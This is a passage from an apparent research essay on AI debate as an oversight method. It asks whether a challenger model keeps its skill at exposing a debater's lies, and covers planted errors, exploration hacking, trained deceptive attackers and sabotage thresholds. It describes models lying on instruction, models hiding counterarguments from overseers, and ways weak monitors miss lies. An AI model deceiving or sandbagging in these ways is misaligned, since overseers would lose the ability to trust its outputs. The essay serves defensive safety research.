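Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they instructed Alice to give wrong final answers while Bob had his usual instructions. Her first lies were clumsy. She jumped to conclusions that didn't follow from her own analysis, and once wrote, where the judge could see it, that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as an Alice who had never received it. That fits Demski's guess that a debater's first lies would be easy to expose. But Alice also recovered in a version of the test without Bob, so his challenges may have had little to do with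 it.

In that experiment, Alice lied often at the start of training, while Bob was learning too. By the end she had stopped, and the experiment didn't test whether Bob could still catch a lie. Kenton and colleagues call prompted lying a relatively mild test, and leave tests of models that have learned to misbehave for later work.

None of these experiments trained a challenger against an honest opponent for a long time and then tested it against a skilled liar. Guan and Hou's Bob never became good enough at judging subclaims to have much skill to lose. KataGo trained for years without meeting the positions in which it later lost, but it had never learned to play them, so its losses don't show whether a challenger that once knew how to expose a lie would still know after a million honest answers.

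## Practising and testing a challenge that is seldom needed

To find out whether Bob can still catch Alice lying, a developer can make her lie at a fixed rate, insert false claims into her arguments, or train a copy of her to attack Bob. Someone who doubts that self-play keeps Bob in practice could still accept debate if these methods worked and didn't take too many resources.

### A small chance of every mistake

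In the 1975 paper that discussed unreached subgames, Selten also proposed a way to give every position some chance of being reached. He supposed that players' hands tremble, so that every available move has at least a small minimum probability, whatever the player intends. A player who would respond badly in some position then loses a little on average, however unlikely the position is. Game theorists call a game with these minimum probabilities a perturbed game. A pair of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if Nash equilibria of the perturbed game approach it as the minimums shrink to zero.

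In the simplest version of the worked game, Bob sees lies without effort and Alice wins whenever he accepts. A passive Bob is then in equilibrium with an honest Alice. Suppose a rule makes her lie in at least 1% of debates. Bob gains 2 points by challenging each lie, or at least 0.02 per debate on average, so he can no longer be passive in equilibrium. The same argument holds at one lie in a million, so in equilibrium Bob still challenges every lie as the rate shrinks to zero. A passive Bob's exploitability rises from zero when Alice never lies to about twice the forced rate. But a developer who accepts anything within 0.02 of equilibrium would still overlook his passivity at a forced rate of 1%.

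If checking takes effort, forcing Alice to lie at a tiny rate isn't enough to make Bob check. In the earlier example, where checking lowers Bob's payoff by 0.02, he gains by checking only if Alice lies more than 1% of the time.

| | No forced lies | Alice lies at least 0.5% of the time | Alice lies at least 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debates in which Alice lies** | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Debates in which Bob challenges** | 5% | 5% | 100% |
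| **False answers the judge accepts** | 0.95% | 0.95% | 0% |
| **False answers if nobody runs a debate** | 1% | 1% | 2% |

If Alice is forced to answer falsely 0.5% of the time, she chooses to lie another 0.5% of the time, and nothing changes. At a forced rate of 2%, Bob's best strategy is to challenge every answer, and Alice has no reason to add lies. The judge then accepts no false answers, but Bob does twenty times as much work, and anyone who uses Alice's answers without a debate gets twice as many false ones. The judge also has to be reliable, because 98% of the answers Bob challenges are true. If the judge wrongly upholds one in 200 of those challenges, about 0.5% of all answers are true but rejected.

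Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks by forcing lies only during training, when nobody relies on the answers. Bob's incentives stop mattering once training ends, and he keeps whatever skill he gained from the forced lies.

### Where the forced lies fall

The count of primes up to 20 shows how much practice a minimum rate gives Bob at each position. Alice can say there are eight, which is true, or nine. If she says nine, she has to put the extra prime in the lower or upper half of the range. Suppose she prefers the truth, prefers the lower half when she lies, and a rule gives every move a probability of at least 2%.

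| What Alice claims | Probability | Times in a million debates |
|---|---|---|
| Eight primes | 98% | 980,000 |
| Nine primes, with the extra one in the lower half | 1.96% | 19,600 |
| Nine primes, with the extra one in the upper half | 0.04% | 400 |

Without the rule, Bob would never see the last two claims. Under the rule, if he disputes only the lower half, he loses 400 debates in a million that he could have won. This lowers his average score by 0.0008 points per debate, which training may be too noisy to detect. If the upper half splits again and Alice again has a favourite hiding place, the other place comes up about eight times in a million debates.

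In theory, any minimum probability above zero is enough, because the players have unlimited time to learn. In training, it is better to spread the forced lies evenly over the places where Alice can hide one. If she has to lie in both halves equally often, Bob gets 10,000 lies in each. Selten's definition allows this, since each move at each position can have its own minimum.

### Computing equilibria with trembles

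*Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) built trembles into an algorithm fast enough for practical use. Exact methods already existed, but they needed such precise numbers that they didn't work in practice. Poker programs mostly used counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. For every move at every position, CFR keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better the player would have done by always making that move there. It then chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring moves with negative totals.

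CFR multiplies each new regret at a position by the probability that the opponent's moves lead there, then adds it to the total. If the opponent never goes there, the total doesn't change and the program learns nothing about how to play that position. Bob has the same problem in policy-gradient training, where the reward for catching a lie is multiplied by the chance that Alice tells it.

Farina and colleagues reserve a minimum probability for every move and divide the rest according to regret. With two moves and a minimum of 1% each, that leaves 98% to divide. They proved that this method converges to an equilibrium of the perturbed game, where these minimums apply, at the same worst-case speed as ordinary CFR in the original game.

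Tests of the algorithm used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with a deck of three or five pairs of cards. The measure was each strategy's largest regret at any position, given that play had reached it. A Nash equilibrium doesn't have to do well on this measure, and the two standard algorithms did badly. With five pairs, their largest regret was about a hundred times that of the algorithm with trembles. With three pairs, the better of the two still had a largest regret more than ten times as high.

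The best minimum probabilities were between 0.5% and 1%. At 0.1%, the algorithm took a long time to learn the rare positions, and at 5% or 10% the forced mistakes kept regret fairly high. Trembles also limit how close the strategies can come to equilibrium in the original game. Farina and colleagues suggest reducing the minimum during the run to avoid this, but they expect the benefit to disappear if the minimum falls too quickly.

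Their algorithm approximates an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their own future mistakes as well as their opponent's. This could make Bob too cautious. If he faces a 2% chance of a forced mistake in each of six later rounds, he has only an 89% chance of avoiding them all, so he might not make a challenge that he would win by playing carefully. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow only for their opponent's mistakes. A developer could get something similar by forcing mistakes only on Alice.

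CFR's guarantee also covers only the average of the strategies used during training, whereas developers normally release the final network. If play cycles, the final strategy can be far from that average. Later work, including *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), studies algorithms whose latest strategy converges, which would suit debate better.

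Random moves are more useful for practice in poker than in debate. A poker player has only a few legal moves, so a random one is often a plausible mistake. Alice's moves are pieces of text, and random text is gibberish, which Bob would learn to reject without learning anything about lies. Someone therefore has to write the forced lies and make them convincing.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers have worked on a similar problem with money at stake. An optimistic rollup, the kind of system Mamageishvili and Felten model, carries out transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results there. Validators usually have about seven days to challenge a result. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025.

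A dispute works much like a recursive debate. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes how two validators who disagree about a result keep splitting the computation until they reach a single disputed step, which the main blockchain can check. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a version for Truebit, a system for buying computation from strangers. The solver, who plays Alice's part, commits to the state of the computation at several evenly spaced points. The challenger names the first point that looks wrong, and they repeat the process on the stretch between that point and the one before it. With ten points per round, they need nine rounds to find the disputed step in a computation of a billion steps.

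Someone still has to check the results, so rollups face the verifier's dilemma. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* illustrates the problem with an analogy: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered three ways of paying people to check. Paying them for checking doesn't ensure that they look carefully, and paying them for finding errors works only if they expect errors to exist. The third way, which Truebit uses, is to pay for finding errors and make sure that there are some. The solver prepares a correct and an incorrect answer, and about once in a thousand tasks a random draw obliges the solver to post the incorrect one. During a forced error the usual rule is reversed, so the solver loses money by posting the correct answer. A verifier who reports the error wins a jackpot.

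The jackpot has to cover all the checks that find nothing. If one check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. Truebit never pays out more than a third of its jackpot fund at once, so the fund needs at least $3,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, or $5 to $50 for a task that costs $1 to perform.

By the same arithmetic, if checking lowers Bob's payoff in the worked game by 0.02 and a planted lie appears once in a thousand debates, he checks only if catching one earns him at least 20 points instead of 2. Raising the reward is easy because Bob's points are not money, and it gives him a reason to check, but it doesn't give him more examples to learn from. A million debates would contain a thousand planted lies whatever the reward, and a rare large reward makes training noisier than a frequent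 small one.

Forced errors have to be unpredictable, because a solver who knows that an error was forced could tell a friend, who would collect the jackpot without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of the jackpot Truebit's "Achilles' heel". *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes a scheme without forced errors or jackpots, in which several solvers each submit a result and a dispute begins if the results differ. Outsiders may also challenge. This resembles a debate in which both debaters answer at once, so a disagreement can appear without anyone first becoming suspicious.

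### Attention checks and rusty disputes

A less demanding approach is to check occasionally that the validators are doing their work. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a test in which the blockchain sometimes picks a validator at random after someone posts a result. The result is a short code calculated from two others, and the validator must supply those two in time or pay a penalty. It can do this if it has carried out the computation itself.

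If staying attentive costs a validator *c* per period, a test occurs with probability *π*, there are *N* validators and the penalty is *P*, then a validator does best to stay attentive when

*c* ≤ *πP*/*N*.

A validator who expects everyone to be honest doesn't expect to earn the reward for catching fraud, so the calculation leaves that reward out. In Lee's example, running a validator costs $600 a month, or about $0.14 for each ten-minute period. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods is enough, or about one every two and a half days. Each validator then faces a test roughly every 25 days.

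Lee also considers a cheat who can make sure no test takes place when a false result is posted. The validators still catch the false result, because they do the computation every time in case there is a test. Similarly, Bob should catch Alice's real lie even if that debate has no planted error, as long as he can't tell in advance which debates contain planted errors.

However, the test checks only that the validator did the computation, not that the validator could win a dispute about it. Lee's analysis assumes that an attentive validator always detects fraud and that whoever is right always wins the dispute. Obfuscated arguments and lack of practice make the equivalent assumptions about Bob doubtful.

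Real disputes seem to be very rare, so the procedures for resolving them get little use. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected people to resort to Truebit's verification game "only rarely, if at all", because the penalties for wrong answers and groundless challenges were high. Lee writes that validators have little or nothing to do on the main blockchain while nobody commits fraud. *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (The Block, 2024) reports that Optimism's main network gained fault proofs, which let users challenge invalid withdrawals, only in June 2024. Even Arbitrum's illustration of a dispute replays events from a test network. When a rollup has no disputes, outsiders can't tell from that whether its validators are checking for fraud.

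A procedure that seldom runs can have bugs that go unnoticed, as the rollup developer Cartesi found. In June 2025 it launched a small application holding $1,000 worth of tokens as bait, protected by a new dispute system. According to Cartesi's *goodbye 2025*, a live stress test in October found a temporary liveness bug, meaning the system could get stuck. Cartesi's *prt honeypot postmortem* calls for automated tests that every dispute eventually ends, and for an alert when no match in a dispute has had an available move for several hours. An attention test like Lee's would not have found this bug, because it never starts a dispute.

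### Planting errors in debates

Planted errors should require far fewer resources in debate than in Truebit. If 2% of training debates contain one, the extra computation is about 2%, and nobody has to fund a jackpot. Developers can also begin a debate partway down, as KataGo's developers did when they started some games from positions with a ring attack under way. In the earlier example, where a lie could be in any of 15,625 places, giving Bob 100 visits to each would have taken more than 150 million ordinary debates. Starting debates at those places reduces this to about 1.6 million short debates, or about 16,000 if his skill carries over within groups of 100 similar places.

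The hard part is writing errors that resemble the lies Alice would choose to tell. The simplest method is to take one of her true arguments and change something. A program could change "four primes up to 10" to "five", but the subclaims would no longer add up, and Bob would learn to catch arithmetic slips. So the developer has to change everything that depends on the altered claim, including the answers Alice gives when Bob challenges it. The original argument also has to be true, since changing a false claim may make it right.

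Another method is to instruct Alice to lie. She can then defend the lie as skillfully as an assigned wrong answer requires, but this rewards her for lying well. The method also conflicts with Irving and colleagues' suggestion that Bob should read Alice's activations. If the activations contain a trace of the instruction, Bob can learn to look for it, and he would then catch every planted lie but none that she tells on her own initiative. Truebit's solvers could similarly reveal that an error was forced.

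A third method is to train a separate network to win with false answers and use its lies as planted errors. The network's lies should improve as Bob does, and the released Alice never receives a reward for lying. But the developer then has a system trained to deceive and must keep it away from users. The Go experiments suggest that this method is worthwhile but not sufficient, since new adversaries still beat the defender trained this way.

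Bob also needs to practise on plenty of true arguments. If half the arguments he practises on are lies, he may start challenging nearly everything, which would expose Alice to the judge's mistakes. Planting lies at a low rate avoids this, and so does penalising him for challenging claims that turn out to be true. Either way, developers should measure how often he challenges true claims as well as how many lies he catches.

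### Exploration guarantees

A developer also needs evidence that the practice worked. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a complete safety argument would need for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Besides the two claims about equilibrium described earlier, the argument includes the claims that online training keeps the system from getting worse during use and that a small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

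The evidence it offers for having reached some local equilibrium is that further training brings diminishing returns and the outputs look roughly reasonable. An honest Alice and a passive Bob would produce the same evidence. That pair is an exact global equilibrium in the simplest game, so it is also consistent with the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.

The sketch is more concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying something that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce it. This can work because reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In debate, Bob might know a good counterargument but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn of it.

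Bob can also forget how to challenge without such a motive, but the training record looks the same in both cases because he doesn't challenge and his reward stays flat. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards on strategies they haven't tried. The sketch calls the lack of such a guarantee a major gap. It lists several possible approaches, such as training a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and expects that new methods that look inside the network will be needed.

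One of the proposed methods samples many attempts from a trusted model and keeps the best, to estimate how much reward a more thorough search would find. Sampling Bob many times on a planted lie should similarly help a developer tell whether he won't challenge or can't. If he challenges successfully in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a success, which would show that he still has the skill but seldom uses it. If thousands of attempts contain no success, he has probably lost the skill or never had it. He might also be hiding it, so a trusted model's success on the same lie would be a reason for suspicion.

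### Freezing one debater and training the other

The safety case sketch also suggests freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that she wasn't winning only because Bob had left good replies untried. Suppose she lies in 5% of debates and Bob is passive, so her payoff starts at 1. If Bob learns to catch every lie, it falls to 0.9, and the drop reveals that she was lying.

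The test searches for replies that would beat the current Alice. If she is honest, there are none, so her payoff stays at 1 whatever Bob learns. She correctly passes, but a passive Bob passes too.

To test Bob, the developer freezes him and trains Alice, or a copy of her, to win with false answers. She must get no reward for true answers, because she can already win every debate honestly against a passive Bob. If her false answers start winning, Bob's threat to challenge them isn't credible.

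| Alice now | Bob now | Freeze Alice and train Bob | Freeze Bob and train Alice to win with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Catches lies | Alice's payoff stays at 1 | Her lies keep losing |
| Honest | Passive | Alice's payoff stays at 1 | Her lies win |
| Lies in 5% of debates | Passive | Alice's payoff falls to 0.9 if Bob learns | Her lies win |

Either test can pass a bad system if the debater being trained doesn't learn. Suppose Bob starts by challenging 1% of the time, and each update compares eight attempts at the same debate. When Alice lies, there is about an 8% chance that any of the eight includes a challenge, and if none does, Bob learns nothing from that lie. Alice's payoff may then stay at 1 even though she lies. The developer could start from a Bob who challenges half the time, or train him on planted errors first. A copy of Alice could also fail to find lies that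 work, through lack of exploration or through exploration hacking, so the second test needs an exploration guarantee for the attacker.

Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo was a test of the second type. The first adversary took little compute to train, and a new one succeeded after KataGo was patched, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a system is robust. A developer should train several attackers from different starting points and retrain them after every repair.

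The attacker should also be free to choose its questions. Suppose Bob catches 99% of lies but misses every lie about one subject, which accounts for 1% of questions. An attacker given random questions wins about 1% of the time, but one that can choose its questions wins every time. The second rate is the relevant one if Alice would wait for a question she expected to win.

### What 300 caught flaws show

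The developer can also use planted errors to estimate how often Bob misses a flaw. Waiting for real lies would be slow. If Alice lies once in 10,000 debates, it takes about three million debates to collect 300 lies, and the developer may not know which debates contained them.

Suppose instead that the developer plants 300 independent flaws and Bob challenges and wins every time. If his true miss rate were *m*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *m* is just under 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that Bob misses fewer than about one in a hundred flaws of this kind. With no misses in *n* flaws, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

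| Planted flaws | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row matters if the 300 flaws are really ten kinds with 30 examples of each. The developer can then say that Bob's miss rate is below 1% for the mixture, but only that it is below 9.5% for any particular kind. The test gives no limit for lies that aren't in the mixture.

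Even a miss rate of 1% could be a serious weakness. If Bob overlooks flaws at random, Alice can't gain much by lying. But if he always overlooks one kind of flaw that makes up 1% of the test, an Alice who had discovered it would use only that kind, and Bob would miss all of her lies. A random sample of 300 flaws has about a 5% chance of including none of that kind.

The calculation also assumes that Bob hasn't seen the flaws before. If he misses ten, trains on those ten and then catches all 300 on a second attempt, the result is only weak evidence that he would catch new ones. The developer needs another 300 that Bob hasn't seen. The test should also contain arguments without flaws, because if Bob can locate a flaw once he looks, he would get a perfect score on flawed arguments by disputing everything.

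These figures are a reason to combine the two approaches. Planting 3,000 flaws takes few resources and puts a tight limit on how often familiar lies succeed, while a trained attacker can search for unfamiliar ones. When the attacker finds a lie that works, the developer can plant variations of it to measure how large the weakness is and to give Bob practice.

### Training that continues during use

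A test shows how Bob behaves at one moment, but the questions people ask may later change. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore proposes to keep training both debaters while the system is in use. Debates evaluate every answer or action, and the developer updates the models after every *k* debates, using the same reward as before.

The argument relies on low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can't do much damage. If a single decision can lose at most *ρ*, and the system makes *T* decisions in total and updates after every *k* of them, a perfect training objective would keep its total loss from exceeding an aligned system's by more than a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*. Updating twice as often halves this limit. Making a hundred times as many decisions multiplies it by only ten, so the limit per decision falls.

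The training objective depends on Bob catching Alice's lies, though. Suppose new questions lead Alice to lie in 30% of her answers, and the developer updates the models every 1,000 answers. If Bob catches 90% of the 300 lies in the first batch, 270 lose, and the first update pushes Alice firmly back toward honesty. If he challenges only 1% of them, three lose and 297 win, so he has three useful examples to learn from and Alice mostly learns that lying works. Until Alice starts lying, online training gives Bob only honest debates, in which his skill can continue to fade. Mixing planted errors into the continuing training would prevent this, provided that developers remove the errors before anyone uses the answers.

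In the sketch, the research system works inside an isolated datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. This arrangement's safety depends on sabotage needing more bad actions than the system's error rate allows. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage would take 50 bad actions. The run would probably contain about ten, too few for sabotage. But if Alice changes and Bob fails to notice, 30% of the actions, or 3,000, could be bad.

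The sketch adds a final check in which a separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and people use the paper only if it passes every debate. Like repeated runs of a proof verifier, repeated debates don't help against a flaw that the checking model never notices. Training that model on papers with planted flaws would do more to catch such flaws than adding debates.

When a single action could be disastrous, updating the models afterwards is too late, and the sketch acknowledges that its claims about online training and small numbers of errors then fail. One idea in the sketch is to hold debates on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Bob would then have to catch a new kind of lie the first time it appears, with no chance to learn from missing it.
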